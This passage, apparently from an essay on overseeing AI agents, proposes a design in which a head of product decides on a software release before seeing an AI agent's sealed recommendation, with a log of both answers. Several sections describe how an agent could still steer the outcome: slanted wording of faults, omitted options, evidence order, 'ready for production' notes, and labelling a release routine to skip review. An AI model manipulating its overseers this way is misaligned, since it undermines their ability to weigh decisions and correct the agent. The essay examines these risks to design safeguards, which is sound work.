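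4. A form asks for a decision and a reason. Both fields are empty and required, and the agent has no permission to write in them.
5. Once the head of product saves the form, the software reveals the agent's view. The head of product can then revise the decision, but the software keeps the first answer.
6. A log stores the evidence as the head of product saw it, both answers, the agent's view and the time of each step.

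Suppose the head of product writes, "Wait until Tuesday. A missed appointment is worse than a late feature." The agent's view then appears, proposing a Friday release with the feature off for anyone who has changed time zones. The head of product adopts this plan because it gives the clinics what they want without putting the 300 patients at risk.

The log shows that the workaround came from the agent and that the head of product had prioritized patients' appointments before seeing it. If the agent's proposal had been at the top of the page, the company would have made the same release on Friday, but it would have no record of whether anyone had weighed the appointments against the deadline.

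The agent might instead have argued for releasing to everyone, and the head of product might have given in. The log would record the switch, but not whether it was due to a good argument or to tiredness. In the trial at the fictional farming cooperative, analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed. After 30 or 40 releases, the company could at least see how often the head of product switches and ask someone else to review those cases.

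### Where the agent still influences the decision

If the agent's view is sealed, its summary can still influence the person's decision. The agent chose which faults to include, and it could describe the same fault as "a minor reminder delay" or as "patients may miss appointments". Even "0.4% of patients" and "300 patients" can leave different impressions. The company could have a fixed script report the test results, and require both the percentage and the number of patients. Showing the agent's complete record would not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who saw a long list of an agent's steps missed small errors that had large consequences.

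The choice of options can also decide the outcome. A form that offers only "release" and "wait" leaves out releasing to some patients, and an agent that writes the options can omit the ones it would not recommend. The team could write a standard list in advance and add a box for other answers, but the list would probably not include the time-zone workaround, which someone had to think of for this case.

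Order also matters. The head of product may take the deadline more seriously if the clinics' requests come before the failed test. The software can shuffle the options, but shuffling the evidence could make it harder to follow. It is probably better for the team to choose a fixed order for the evidence before it knows the results.

An agent can also influence the decision outside the form. Asking about a release on Friday afternoon already implies that the software is ready, and a note in the code that reads "ready for production" reveals the agent's view without the person having to open anything. The head of product can also ask the agent for its opinion in another window. By this stage the agent may have made dozens of design choices, including the one that caused the problem with time zones, and withholding its opinion of the release doesn't change them.

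### What the design costs

Reading the evidence and writing an answer might take ten minutes, while approving a recommendation might take one. A company that makes two such decisions a week would spend an extra 18 minutes a week, and one that makes 40 a day would spend an extra six hours a day. The design therefore suits the few releases that involve a real conflict of priorities, and someone has to decide which ones those are. If the agent decides, it can avoid the procedure by describing a release as routine.

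Writing an answer first may also make the head of product more reluctant to accept a better one, as it apparently did for the veterinary radiologists. Someone in a hurry can type "wait" and "see evidence" just to unlock the agent's view. And if managers use the log to assign blame, people may write reasons that protect them instead of their real reasons.

The work also stops until somebody answers. A weekend's delay does little harm to a calendar feature, but delaying a security fix could leave patients' records exposed. Letting the agent proceed after a timeout would get the fix out, but it would also let the agent settle the question about the clinics' deadline whenever the head of product was away. The company could instead authorize the agent in advance to release urgent security fixes, and have a person review them the next morning.
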